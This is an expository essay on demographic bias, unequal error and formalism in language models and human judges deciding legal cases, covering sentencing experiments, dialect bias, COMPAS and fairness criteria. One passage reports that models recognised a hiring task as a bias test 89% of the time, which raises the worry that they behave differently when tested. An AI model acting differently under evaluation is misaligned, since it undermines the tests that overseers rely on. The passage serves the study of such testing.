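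Two features of the experiment could inflate the gap for couples. Changing the narrator's sex also changed the partner's, so the models may have been protecting women rather than condemning men. Gemini 3 Pro scored the replies, and its bias could have affected the scores because the replies often revealed the narrator's sex by mentioning "your girlfriend" or "your boyfriend".

Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution*, avoided the problem with the partner's sex by changing each person's sex separately. They took 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly towards someone, and wrote four versions of each, one for every combination of the two people's sexes. Four models then decided whether the poster was at fault.

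GPT-5 mini changed its verdict in 10.7% of the comparisons. Of these changes, 3,502 favoured women and 1,326 favoured men. Random variation should produce about the same number of changes in each direction, so the difference, which is 4.8% of all comparisons, is the evidence of bias. The other three models also favoured women, by 1.7% to 5.2%.

The sex of the other person mattered much more than the sex of the person being judged. Depending on the model, the odds of blame were 9% to 52% lower when the person being judged was a woman, and 2.7 to 9.2 times as high when the other person was a woman. How much this changes the chance of blame depends on how close the case is. Multiplying the odds by 9.2 would raise a 50% chance of blame to 90%, but a 1% chance only to about 8.5%. Most of the posts were not close cases, which is why so few verdicts changed.

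A test that changed only the defendant's sex would miss most of this effect. JudiFair changes the victim's sex separately, and the older models it tested showed little sign of the same pattern. A female victim significantly lengthened sentences in two models and shortened them in one, by at most 1.3 months on a 24-month sentence. The victim's ethnicity had a clearer effect. Eight models gave longer sentences when the victim belonged to a minority, and none gave shorter ones. Blaming someone for a quarrel and choosing a prison term for a proven crime are different tasks, so a bias in one may not appear in the other. The size of the gap also varies between experiments on blame. Popular AI's *AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?*, a November 2026 survey of the research, mentions one in which men received only 0.16 points more fault on a scale from 0 to 7.

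The strongest evidence that a bias has become small comes from hiring, where Vohra and Ravikiran found no reliable racial gap in five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An experiment can also miss a bias because it is too small, so they used an earlier experiment to decide in advance what size of gap would matter, and added 12,000 places in disguised rankings of job applicants. This showed that any penalty was smaller than that gap. They could not rule out a penalty of that size in rankings of loan applicants and patients. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank at least as much as any demographic signal did.

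The same experiment supports the worry that models recognise fairness tests. The models described the request as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time when candidates differed only in their names, but only 2% of the time when the applications also varied in quality.

### Prestige and sympathy for victims

Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, studied status instead of sex or race. Liu gave five models, including ChatGPT 5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairs of short invented cases and averaged ten answers to each.

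In one pair of cases, a company had discriminated against its employees, and only the company's prestige varied. The models ordered the prestigious company to pay between 1.6 and 3 times as much as the ordinary one, compared with about 3 times in the human research Liu used as a benchmark. In another pair, either a doctor or a receptionist had stolen from patients. DeepSeek V3.1 sentenced the doctor to about 13 months more than the receptionist, while three other models gave the two sentences within about three months of each other, in either direction. In the human benchmark, the doctor received eight months more. In a third pair, an expert witness came from either Yale or Ohio State. This difference affected the models' willingness to impose a death sentence much less than it affected people's.

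Liu also tested the "virtuous victim" effect, a tendency to see people as more moral because someone has wronged them. The models rated a student's character on a nine-point scale after a classmate had borrowed her iPad and either returned it or broken it. The student did nothing different, but the broken iPad raised her rating by 0.5 to 1.9 points, compared with 0.5 points among people. In cases of sexual assault, people in the human benchmark gave lower ratings to a victim who had first consented to intimacy and then withdrawn consent. The two models that answered both versions gave both victims the maximum score of nine, so the scale could not have shown a difference.

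These results are suggestive at best. Each condition used a single story, and ten answers are too few when they vary widely. Gemini's awards against the prestigious company, for example, ranged from $20 million to $325 million.

Some of these gaps may also have a legal justification, so they aren't all necessarily bias. Courts that award damages to punish a company may consider its wealth, and a prestigious company is probably richer. A doctor who steals from patients may also have abused a position of trust, which is an aggravating factor in many legal systems. A better test would keep the company's finances and the thief's duties the same and change only the prestige.

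### Dialect instead of a label

A model can easily notice a statement such as "Defendant is from an ethnic minority", and its developers can easily train it to handle such statements carefully. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) therefore did not mention race. They gave models the same message in African American English and in standard American English, and asked about its writer. One pair of messages began "I be so happy" and "I am so happy".

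They tested twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In one imaginary trial, the defendant had committed murder, and the only other information was a statement by the defendant in one of the two dialects. The models chose the death penalty for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of standard English. The models also convicted speakers of African American English more often when the crime was unspecified. A model given so little information may rely on stereotypes more than it would with a full case file, so these results are a poor basis for estimating the size of the gap in real trials.

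The comparison with explicit labels matters more for fairness testing. When Hofmann and colleagues asked the models directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive stereotypes. When only the dialect suggested race, the stereotypes were all negative. Training on human feedback had improved what the models wrote about race without removing the negative associations with the dialect. JudiFair would not detect this kind of bias, because its case files are court documents in formal Chinese. Such bias could matter in a system that processes witness statements, messages or transcripts.

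More recent work suggests that the problem persists, though it concerns descriptions of people instead of verdicts. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found that ten models associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative descriptions relevant to housing than they did standard English. Standard Nigerian English, which has high prestige in Nigeria, reversed the pattern in some contexts. This suggests that the models responded partly to the dialect's prestige and not only to the speaker's likely race or nationality.

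Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and aggression. The gap in ratings between dialects was larger when a model rated both tweets together. Contrary to the earlier result, naming the dialect widened the gap further. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will show less bias whenever a sensitive characteristic is explicit.

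*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) traces part of the problem to training. African American English makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, partly because filters remove it disproportionately. The programs that score a model's answers during later training also tend to give standard English higher scores.

### Bias in human courts

Demographic gaps in American federal sentencing are larger than most of the effects in JudiFair. In *Demographic Differences in Federal Sentencing* (2023), the U.S. Sentencing Commission accounted for recorded differences such as criminal history and the recommended guideline range. It found that women received sentences 29.2% shorter than men's, and Black men received sentences 13.4% longer than white men's. Among men sent to prison, the Black-white gap was 4.7%, which means much of the overall difference came from decisions about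 who got probation.

These comparisons are less reliable than counterfactual pairs because the records may leave out differences that judges could lawfully consider, such as a minor role in the crime. They also begin after prosecutors have chosen the charges. Marit Rehavi and Sonja Starr (2014) started from the arrest and found that Black men received sentences almost 10% longer than comparable white men. At least half of the gap came from the initial charges, especially those with mandatory minimum sentences. A model that sentenced everyone fairly on the charges it was given would still pass on the disparity in charging.

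Experiments on legal professionals are more like the tests of models. In *Does Unconscious Racial Bias Affect Trial Judges?* (2009), Jeffrey Rachlinski and colleagues gave 133 American judges written cases. Two cases did not state the defendant's race, but some judges were first shown words associated with Black Americans, flashed too quickly to read. The words had no clear overall effect, though judges with a stronger automatic preference for white people tended to be harsher after seeing them. In a third case, which stated the defendant's race, white judges treated Black and white defendants about equally, and Black judges were less ready to convict the Black defendant. The researchers concluded that judges can compensate for their biases when they know race is an issue and are motivated to do so. The contrast between the cases resembles the difference in how GPT-4 treats explicit race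 and dialect, although the causes may be unrelated.

In a larger experiment, Christopher Robertson and colleagues (2019) gave 467 American prosecutors the same case but varied the suspect's race and class. Neither had a detectable effect on the prosecutors' decisions. The result suggests that a test with one written case and one changed label may miss whatever produces disparities in practice, so it doesn't show that real outcomes are free of bias. The same caution applies to tests of models.

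Defendants have found it hard to use statistics of this kind in court. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia relied on a statistical analysis in which the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white. The US Supreme Court upheld the sentence because he had not proved intentional discrimination in his own case. California rejected that requirement in its Racial Justice Act of 2020, which allows claims based on statistics about similar cases. But *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) reports that a state committee found only three such claims that a trial court had decided on the merits after a hearing. Two failed because the courts rejected the expert's method and wanted examples of people whom prosecutors had charged differently for similar conduct.

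Bias could be easier to prove when a language model decides the case. With access to the model and the exact instruction the court used, a defence lawyer could change the defendant's or victim's race in the case file and run both versions many times. A consistent gap between the resulting sentences would be evidence about that defendant's own case, which no human judge can provide.

### What happens when courts try to remove bias

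The simplest remedy is to delete the characteristic. This works well for a fact that appears in only one sentence and has no bearing on the case, such as the judge's savings. Sex and ethnicity are harder to delete because names, family relationships or the crime itself may reveal them. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* notes that, in a test of nine models, the prose of résumés still revealed demographic identity after identifying details had been removed. A court could translate dialect into standard English, but this would change the evidence, and a mistranslation could harm the speaker.

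Deleting a characteristic also leaves in place the effects of facts related to it. In JudiFair, pretrial restrictions on a defendant's liberty lengthened sentences in eight models. If courts detain migrants more often before trial because they have no local address, a model will still give migrants longer sentences even when the case file omits where they come from. The court would also need to keep the deleted information to check whether outcomes differed between groups.

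*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) examines race-blind charging, in which prosecutors make an initial decision from a file with signs of race removed. California has required this since 2025. If Robertson and colleagues are right that a stated race has little effect on prosecutors, hiding it will do little to reduce disparities that begin with policing or criminal records.

Another remedy is to tell the model to ignore the characteristic. In 2023 Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on Claude 2 with 70 kinds of decisions, including loans and housing. Without such instructions, the model tended to favour women and non-white people. Telling it that discrimination was illegal, or that it must ignore demographic information, greatly reduced the differences. Kondapally and colleagues had less success with dialect. Their instructions reduced bias in most cases, but the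 results depended on the wording and varied between runs. Instructions can also cover only the biases people anticipate, and few would think to tell a model to ignore the level of the court.

Kondapally and colleagues also retrained models to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the gap for five of the traits when a model was given one tweet at a time, but the improvement was inconsistent when the model was given two together. A court that wanted to use this method would have to test the model in the same format its judges would use.

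Retraining for equal scores also requires deciding which score is right. Kondapally and colleagues used the scores for standard English as the target for both dialects. The choice is less obvious for sentencing. Judge D, in the earlier example, gives women 20 months and men 28 for a burglary that deserves 24. Training a model like Judge D to treat women as it treats men would give everyone 28 months, and training it the other way would give everyone 20. A court could instead run each file once as a man's and once as a woman's and average the two sentences, which would give 24. But if the model gave women 30 months and men 38, the average would be 34, which is ten months too long.

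## Unequal error: whether mistakes fall more heavily on some groups

In the earlier example, all of Judge E's errors fell on men, but they cancelled out, so Judge E passed a bias test. Judge E's fault is unequal error, which means decisions are further from the right answer, in either direction, for one group than for another.

### Bias without unequal error

Hu and colleagues call this fault "imbalanced inaccuracy" and measure error against the sentence that the real court imposed. To show how it differs from bias, they imagine that the courts gave men and women 150 months each, and that a model gives men 100 months and women 200. The model is heavily biased, because being a woman doubles the sentence. But it is off by 50 months for both sexes, so its errors are equal.

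To look for unequal error across the dataset, Hu and colleagues rerun the regression from the bias test, but replace the logarithm of the sentence with |y − b|, where y is the model's sentence in months and b is the benchmark sentence. Each coefficient then measures how many months a changed fact adds to the error. Hu and colleagues appear to compare every version of a file with the one sentence the court imposed in the original case. Within a single file, the effect of changing the defendant from a man to a woman is then

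|y(female) − b| − |y(male) − b|

This ties the measure closely to bias. Suppose the court gave 24 months. A model that gives the man 30 and the woman 33 is three months harsher on the woman, and its error is also three months larger for her. If it gives them 15 and 18 instead, it is still three months harsher on the woman, but its error is three months smaller for her. Within one file, the gap in sentences and the gap in errors differ in size only when the court's sentence lies between the model's two sentences, as in the example with 100 and 200 months. This link probably explains part of Hu and colleagues' finding that models with more biased labels also had unequal error on more labels.

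Over many files, the regression can still find a fault like Judge E's. Suppose describing the defendant as a man puts the sentence a year above the benchmark in half the files and a year below it in the rest. The average bias is zero, but the average error for men is a year larger.

### Fourteen models out of fifteen

At temperature 0, 14 of the 15 models had more labels with a significant effect on the size of the error than chance would explain. The average model had 22 such labels out of 65, when chance would produce about nine. Gemini Flash 1.5 had the most, with 35. LFM 40B is a borderline case among the 14, because chance alone would produce a count as high as its own about 5% of the time under one of Hu and colleagues' two significance thresholds and 11% of the time under the other.

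The model that passed, a small version of DeepSeek R1, had significant effects for only nine labels. But its error was 4.3 months larger when the defendant was a woman and 7.2 months smaller when the defendant belonged to an ethnic minority, and effects this clear would very rarely occur by chance. The test is based on the number of significant effects, not their size, so a model can pass while treating two important groups very differently.

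Qwen2.5 7B had the largest gaps for these groups, with errors 10 months larger for women and 10.3 months smaller for minorities. Six models had significantly larger errors for women, and the same six had smaller errors for minorities. The bias results contained a similar pairing, which could come from a coding error, so these figures need the same caution. The appendix also has at least one likely mistake. For Mistral Small 3, it lists effects of at most 0.12 "months" on 19 labels, although the main results give this model 18 labels with unequal error and 19 with bias. The appendix table probably repeats the bias results by mistake.

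At temperature 1, only six of thirteen models had more effects than chance would explain at the 0.1 level. The number of labels with effects in Phi 4 fell from 25 to eight, but the model's average error rose slightly, from 48 months to 51. The added randomness seems to have hidden the pattern without bringing sentences closer to the benchmark on average.

A court could also remove unequal error by sentencing everyone equally badly. If Judge E began sentencing women at random too, the errors would be equal, but nobody would be better off. A test for unequal error is therefore useful only alongside a measure of how large the errors are.

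### Five years out, but in which direction?

Hu and colleagues measure accuracy in two ways. The mean absolute error is the average distance from the benchmark in months, and the mean absolute percentage error expresses each distance as a percentage of the benchmark:

mean absolute error = (1/n) Σ |y_i − b_i|

mean absolute percentage error = (100/n) Σ |y_i − b_i| / b_i

The first measure averages 64.9 months across the fifteen models. The DeepSeek model did best, with 46 months, and LFM 40B did worst, with 111. The percentage error averages 219%, or 194% without LFM 40B. On either measure, these models were far too inaccurate to sentence anyone.

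From the figure of 219%, Hu and colleagues infer that the models' decisions are generally several times harsher than the real ones. The figure can't show this, because the vertical bars in the formula remove the direction of each error. Suppose a model sentences ten offenders. A court gave nine of them 180 months, and the model gives them 112. The court gave the tenth offender two months, and the model gives 39. The mean absolute error is

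(9 × 68 + 37) / 10 = 64.9 months

and the mean percentage error is

(9 × 37.8% + 1,850%) / 10 ≈ 219%

This model matches both published averages, yet it is more than five years too lenient in nine out of ten cases. Most of the percentage error comes from one short prison sentence, because the formula divides the error by the sentence's length.

The inference has some basis. A sentence can't fall below zero, so a lenient error can't exceed 100% of the benchmark. With an average error of 219%, some offenders must have received far longer terms from the models than from the courts.

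Combining the results on bias and error gives better evidence. Naming a high court, which lengthened sentences, also increased the error in eleven models and reduced it in none. If extra months took the sentences further from the benchmark, most of the sentences that changed must already have been too long. Similarly, giving the defendant no savings, which usually shortened sentences, reduced the error in ten models. So the models were probably too harsh overall, at least in files where an edit changed the sentence. An average error that kept the plus and minus signs would show whether they were, but Hu and colleagues do not report one.

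### COMPAS and two kinds of mistake

Comparing errors between groups became prominent in a dispute about risk scores. Northpointe's COMPAS program scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues at the newsroom ProPublica, 2016) compared the scores of 7,214 defendants with their arrest records over the next two years, treating any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending.

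| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate: share of those with no new arrest whom COMPAS rated higher-risk | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: share of those with a new arrest whom COMPAS rated low-risk | 28% | 48% |
| Precision: share of those rated higher-risk who had a new arrest | 63% | 59% |
| Share of all ratings that were wrong | 36% | 33% |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe relied on the third row, which shows that a higher-risk rating meant nearly the same thing for both groups. ProPublica replied that the program looks very different to the defendants it wrongly labels as future criminals.

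Hu and colleagues cite a 2016 Northpointe report defending COMPAS as one of the origins of their measure. Both ignore the direction of errors, and the last row of the table shows why this is a weakness. COMPAS was wrong about Black and white defendants almost equally often, so a test that ignores direction would find little unequal error. But 60% of its mistakes about Black defendants overstated the risk, compared with 43% of its mistakes about white defendants. Overstating the risk may send a defendant to jail, while understating it may let them go home. Likewise, a sentence fifty months too long and one fifty months too short are errors of the same size with very different consequences for the person serving them. A tester should therefore report the two directions separately.

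Critics of ProPublica argued that a score of 5 was too low to count as a prediction of reoffending. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that the gap in error rates remained with a much higher cutoff. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how ProPublica built its dataset had raised the calculated two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake made little difference to the false positive and false negative rates.

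### Why the measures conflict

Both sides could be right because the two groups had different base rates, the shares of people who were later arrested again. In the data Chouldechova used, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Chouldechova showed that when base rates differ, a program whose high-risk label is equally reliable for both groups cannot also have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate for both.

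Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, and 50% of the first group and 30% of the second will reoffend. In both groups, the program's high-risk label is right 60% of the time, and the program misses 40% of the people who will reoffend.

| | Group with 50% base rate | Group with 30% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Will reoffend and have the label | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone with the label | 500 | 300 |
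| Have the label but will not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 ≈ 17% |

The program catches 60% of reoffenders, which is 300 people in one group and 180 in the other. They must make up 60% of everyone with the label, so 500 and 300 people have it. The remaining 200 and 120 are false positives. In symbols, with p for the base rate,

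false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − miss rate)

Only the first factor differs between the groups, so the false positive rates must differ too. Lowering the 40% rate to 17% would make the program unequal in another way. If the label were still right 60% of the time in both groups, the program would miss 74% of the reoffenders in the group with the higher base rate and 40% in the other. If it still missed 40% of reoffenders in both groups, the label would be right 78% of the time in the group with the higher base rate and 60% of the time in the other.

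Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for programs that give each person a probability. The first of their three conditions is calibration, which means, for example, that about 70% of the people in each group who are given a 70% risk reoffend. The other two require both groups to have the same average score among people who will reoffend, and the same average score among people who will not. A program can meet all three conditions only if it predicts everyone's future perfectly or if the base rates are equal. It can come close to meeting all three only when one of those exceptions nearly holds. The proof does not depend on the method of scoring, so it applies to human judges as well.

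Each condition has merit. Without calibration, a judge would have reason to read the same score differently depending on the defendant's group. COMPAS had this problem with men and women. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men, so a judge who treated the ratings alike would overestimate the danger from women. The conditions on average scores keep people who will behave the same way from getting worse scores because of their group. Another criterion, statistical parity, requires the program to label the same share of each group high-risk. Chouldechova sets it aside as hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. In the worked example, it would mean ignoring the difference between 50% and 30%.

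When a court uses the label to set sentences, unequal error rates lead to unequal prison time. Suppose an offender labeled low-risk gets 12 months and one labeled high-risk gets 24. In the worked example, people who will not reoffend serve an average of 16.8 months in the group with the higher base rate and 14.1 months in the other. The 2.7-month difference is due to their groups' base rates.

### Is a gap in error rates unfair?

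Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that such a gap need not be unfair. He imagines people in two rooms, each holding a coin marked with its exact chance of landing heads. A program predicts heads whenever that chance is above half, regardless of the room. Suppose one room has ten coins with an 80% chance of heads and ten with a 20% chance, while the other has ten at 60% and ten at 40%. On average, ten coins land tails in each room. The program will have wrongly predicted heads for two of those ten in the first room and four in the second, so the false positive rates are 20% and 40%. Precision also differs, at 80% and 60%. Yet the program used only the best possible evidence about each coin, so it is hard to see how it wronged anyone in the second room. Hedden concludes that, of the usual statistical criteria, only calibration within groups could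 be a requirement of fairness.

Deborah Hellman gives error rates a larger role in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). Hellman argues that equal reliability concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness usually concerns what the judge does. Hellman therefore looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which reflects how a system weighs the harm of detaining someone needlessly against the harm of releasing someone dangerous. Hellman treats a difference in this ratio between groups as a reason to suspect unfairness, though not proof of it, because the system may be giving less weight to one group's liberty.

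In ProPublica's data there were about three false positives for every two false negatives among Black defendants, and about three for every four among white defendants. On Hellman's view, that difference would justify suspicion. In the worked example, the false positive rates are 40% in one group and 17% in the other, but both groups have one false positive for every false negative (200 of each in the first and 120 of each in the second). So the false positive rates can differ, as arithmetic requires, without the difference in error ratios that worries Hellman.

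Hedden and Hellman disagree less than it first appears, since both accept that a gap can exist without unfairness. The coin example also leaves out what makes suspicion reasonable in a real court. The coins have exact marks and undisputed results, but a new arrest is only a rough sign of a new crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine* that many crimes go unreported and that the difference between recorded and actual crime varies with police resources. If the police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, part of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing, and some of the white defendants whom ProPublica counted as false positives may have reoffended without getting caught. A gap in error rates is a good reason to investigate how the authorities collected the data, but it is a poor basis for judging the program.

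### From arrests to sentences

The theorems are less of an excuse for models that choose sentences. Northpointe could argue that different base rates made some gap unavoidable. But in JudiFair, the male and female defendants come from the same files and differ only in sex, so base rates cannot explain why Gemini Flash 1.5's errors are 7.4 months larger for women.

If a court compared a model's errors for its real male and female defendants, the result could depend on whether it measured error in months or as a percentage of the deserved sentence. Suppose the men deserve 60 months on average and the model is off by 12, while the women deserve 20 months and the model is off by 6. The error is larger for the men in months, but larger for the women as a percentage (30% against 20%). The court would have to decide which measure matters before it could say which group was worse off.

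Chouldechova's result applies more directly to verdicts, because a wrongful conviction is a false positive. Suppose a larger share of defendants is guilty in one group than in another. If the same share of convicted defendants is guilty in both groups, and the court acquits the same share of guilty defendants in both, it must convict a larger share of innocent defendants in the group with the higher rate of guilt. This holds whether or not anyone discovers who was innocent.

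ProPublica could check risk scores against arrests over the next two years, but nothing that happens after a 24-month sentence can show that it should have been 20 months. Even a new crime would not settle the question, because sentences also punish the old one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose risk scores for their review partly because legal correctness is much harder to measure. JudiFair avoids one difficulty of risk scores, that nobody can observe whether people in jail would have reoffended if released. But its benchmark is the court's sentence, which may itself be unfair. If the courts had given women 20 months for burglaries that deserved 24, a model that gave everyone 24 would seem less accurate for women. Where the law allows a range, a model can also differ from the court by several months without either being wrong.

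A tester who distrusts the benchmark can still measure how much sentences vary by running the male and female versions of each file many times, at the temperature the court would use. Different sentences for the same file cannot all be right, so Judge E's average error for men is at least 12 months whatever the right sentence is. Its average error for women could be zero, but it would also be 12 months if the right sentence were 36 months. A wider spread for men therefore proves that their sentences depend more on chance than women's do, but not that their errors are larger.

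## Following the law and departing from it

A tester can catch a judge like Judge C, who was equally harsh to every burglar, only by knowing what the law requires, which is rarely possible when a court can choose from a wide range of sentences. Holger Spamann, a legal scholar at Harvard, and several colleagues instead tested judges by keeping the main facts of a case fixed and changing the law, which should change the decision. They also changed legally irrelevant facts about the parties, which should have no effect. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago later gave the same cases to language models, which responded to the law much more reliably than the judges had. Lawyers disagree about whether the models judged better, because courts have long claimed some power to depart from a rule when it would produce an injustice.

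### A war-crimes appeal with two defendants

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges an appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (their *Online Appendix* reproduces the file). The defendant was the most senior officer in a national army. He had sent ammunition, fuel and salaried officers to a separate army fighting in Bosnia, knowing that it was attacking civilians. The trial court had sentenced him to 27 years for aiding and abetting that army's crimes. Both sides accepted these facts and agreed that he had not specifically directed his help at the crimes. The only question was whether the law required specific direction for a conviction, in which case he had to go free.

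Each judge received one of two precedents from the tribunal's appeals chamber. In *Šainović*, the chamber had rejected the requirement of specific direction. In *Vasiljević*, it had described an aider as someone whose acts are "specifically directed" at a crime. The defence could respond to *Šainović* by arguing that the chamber did not need to settle the point, and the prosecution could respond to *Vasiljević* by arguing that the chamber was not trying to define aiding and abetting.

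Each judge's case also had one of two defendants. Borislav Vuković was a Serb who after retiring chaired the United Serbia Party and advised his government on "Serb victims of Albanian persecution". Ante Horvat was a Croat who became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission with Bosnia, and his lawyers expressed deep regret at the bloodshed. None of this is relevant to specific direction. The two precedents and two defendants made four versions of the case. Each judge decided one version and had 50 minutes to read, decide and write brief reasons.

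The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but they upheld the conviction of the more sympathetic defendant, Horvat, 45 percentage points less often than the other man's. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and legal policy but did not mention the defendants' characteristics.

The experiment was small, with 32 judges in Spamann and Klöhn's original report and 31 in later papers. If half of them saw each defendant, 45 points is a difference of about seven judges. If 14 of 16 upheld Vuković's conviction and 7 of 16 upheld Horvat's, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 2% of the time. The defendant therefore probably did matter, but the true effect could be much smaller than 45 points. The result for precedent is weaker evidence, because an experiment of this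 size would probably not have detected an effect of 25 points. The prosecution's brief also mistakenly stated that *Šainović* "required" specific direction instead of "rejected" it, though the judges' written reasons suggest that this misled nobody.

In a larger experiment, *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann et al. (2021) gave a similar appeal to 299 judges from seven countries and added a precedent that strongly favoured the defendant. They still found no effect of precedent, which removed some of the doubt about the earlier result. Holste and Spamann (2023), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, reviewed the few experiments that directly test the effect of law and called that effect "puzzlingly weak".

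### Law students and GPT-4o

Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making*, compared the judges with 91 students from elite American law schools who had decided the same appeal. Unlike with the judges, the precedent strongly affected the students' decisions and the defendant did not. The two groups also differed in how they read the documents and in the kinds of reasons they gave.

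Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, with the trial judgment and the statute in summary form. GPT-4o behaved like the students. Posner and Saran then tried to make it decide more like a judge, for example by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or by telling it to consider sympathy. It mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. They concluded that GPT-4o is a formalist, meaning that it decides by the stated rule or precedent without regard to sympathy or consequences. Their summary of the work, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), which a language model drafted and they edited, adds that this tendency is deeply embedded in the model's architecture. Failed prompts cannot establish that, because a developer might change the tendency with further training without changing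 the architecture.

"Following the law" also needs careful interpretation here because the tribunal itself was divided. The case file closely follows that of Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav general whom the appeals chamber acquitted in February 2013 because the prosecution had not proved specific direction. Eleven months later, in the real *Šainović* judgment, a differently composed bench rejected that requirement. A judge who set aside either precedent could therefore cite respectable legal authority for doing so. The experiment measured how strongly a decision-maker responds to a precedent, which does not establish whether the resulting decision is correct.

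### A car accident and two states

Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, designed a case with a clearer answer. They asked 61 federal judges to decide a fictitious case about a road accident. The accident had happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both parties lived in the other state. Only one of the two states capped the damages an injured person could recover, so the judge had to decide which state's law applied.

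Klerman and Spamann told some of the judges to imagine that they sat in Wyoming, which has a rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. They told the others to imagine that they sat in South Dakota, which has a standard that the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute applies. In this case the standard pointed to the state where both parties lived. A speed limit is a rule in this sense, while an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Klerman and Spamann also varied which state the accident happened in and which party was more sympathetic, which made eight versions, with seven or eight judges for each.

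The judges followed the law about 77% of the time under Wyoming's rule and less than half the time under South Dakota's standard. The more sympathetic party did no better than the other. In their 2021 draft, Klerman and Spamann described the evidence that rules constrain judges more than standards do as stronger than the evidence that law matters at all. In the published abstract, they call the evidence for both claims weak at best.

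In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave this problem to newer models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result in every run, under both the rule and the standard, though some other models did not. The judges reached it about 52% of the time. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 77% in Wyoming, because if the judges were split evenly between the two courts, only 27% in South Dakota would have reached the correct result. A gap that wide would be highly significant among 61 judges, yet Posner and Saran report no significant difference between the rule and the standard. The two papers probably count some of the decisions differently.

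Since there were only two states to choose from, a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. A score of 52% therefore looks like guesswork, but several consistent habits would produce nearly the same score:

| Judge's habit | Correct in Wyoming | Correct in South Dakota | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the law of the court | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always applies the law of the accident state | 100% | 0% | 50% |
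| Always avoids the cap on damages | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The judges showed signs of both non-random habits. In a later summary, *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (2023), Spamann and Klerman report that judges who should have applied the standard tended to apply the older accident-state rule, and that judges showed some bias towards plaintiffs under both the standard and the rule. The 2021 draft also found that many judges awarded full compensation where the law seemed to require a cap.

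Posner and Saran adopt Klerman and Spamann's definition of an error as "a departure from the law", but concede that under a standard, such a departure may be a legitimate use of discretion. This concession matters for South Dakota, whose standard comes from the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws* (1971), an influential summary of American law. In personal injury cases, the *Restatement* starts from the law of the place of injury but lets another state's law displace it if that state has a more significant relationship. A South Dakota judge who applied the law of the place of injury may have weighed the connections badly but still stayed within the law, whereas a judge in Wyoming had no such discretion.

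The 52% figure is also not an estimate of how often federal judges get the law wrong in real cases, where they normally have clerks to research a technical question like this, lawyers who will point out a mistake, and an appeal court above them. Klerman and Spamann's judges had none of these, so their results may show mainly how little the law constrains a judge whom nobody is checking.

### The case for ignoring sympathy

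American federal judges swear to administer justice "without respect to persons". On a plain reading, GPT-4o followed that standard more closely than the judges did. Horvat's regret and his work for reconciliation might properly have shortened his sentence, but the judges were deciding whether he was guilty, and what he did after he retired has no bearing on whether aiding a crime requires specific direction.

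Calling the judges' response "sympathy" may also make it sound better than it was. The two defendants differed in nationality and in the side they had supported in the war, as well as in remorse. Some of the 45-point gap could therefore reflect hostility to Serbs, a form of the group bias found elsewhere in human courts, and the experiment cannot separate this from compassion. Sympathy also depends partly on presentation. A defendant with a good lawyer will look more remorseful on paper than one with a bad lawyer, so a judge who responds to sympathy may favor people who can afford better representation.

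Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* lists this kind of emotional discipline among the things people want from a judge, along with a reasonably quick decision and conscience, the capacity to recognise when a mechanically correct outcome is wrong. The dispute over formalism is largely about how to have both emotional discipline and conscience.

### Equity, discretion and mercy

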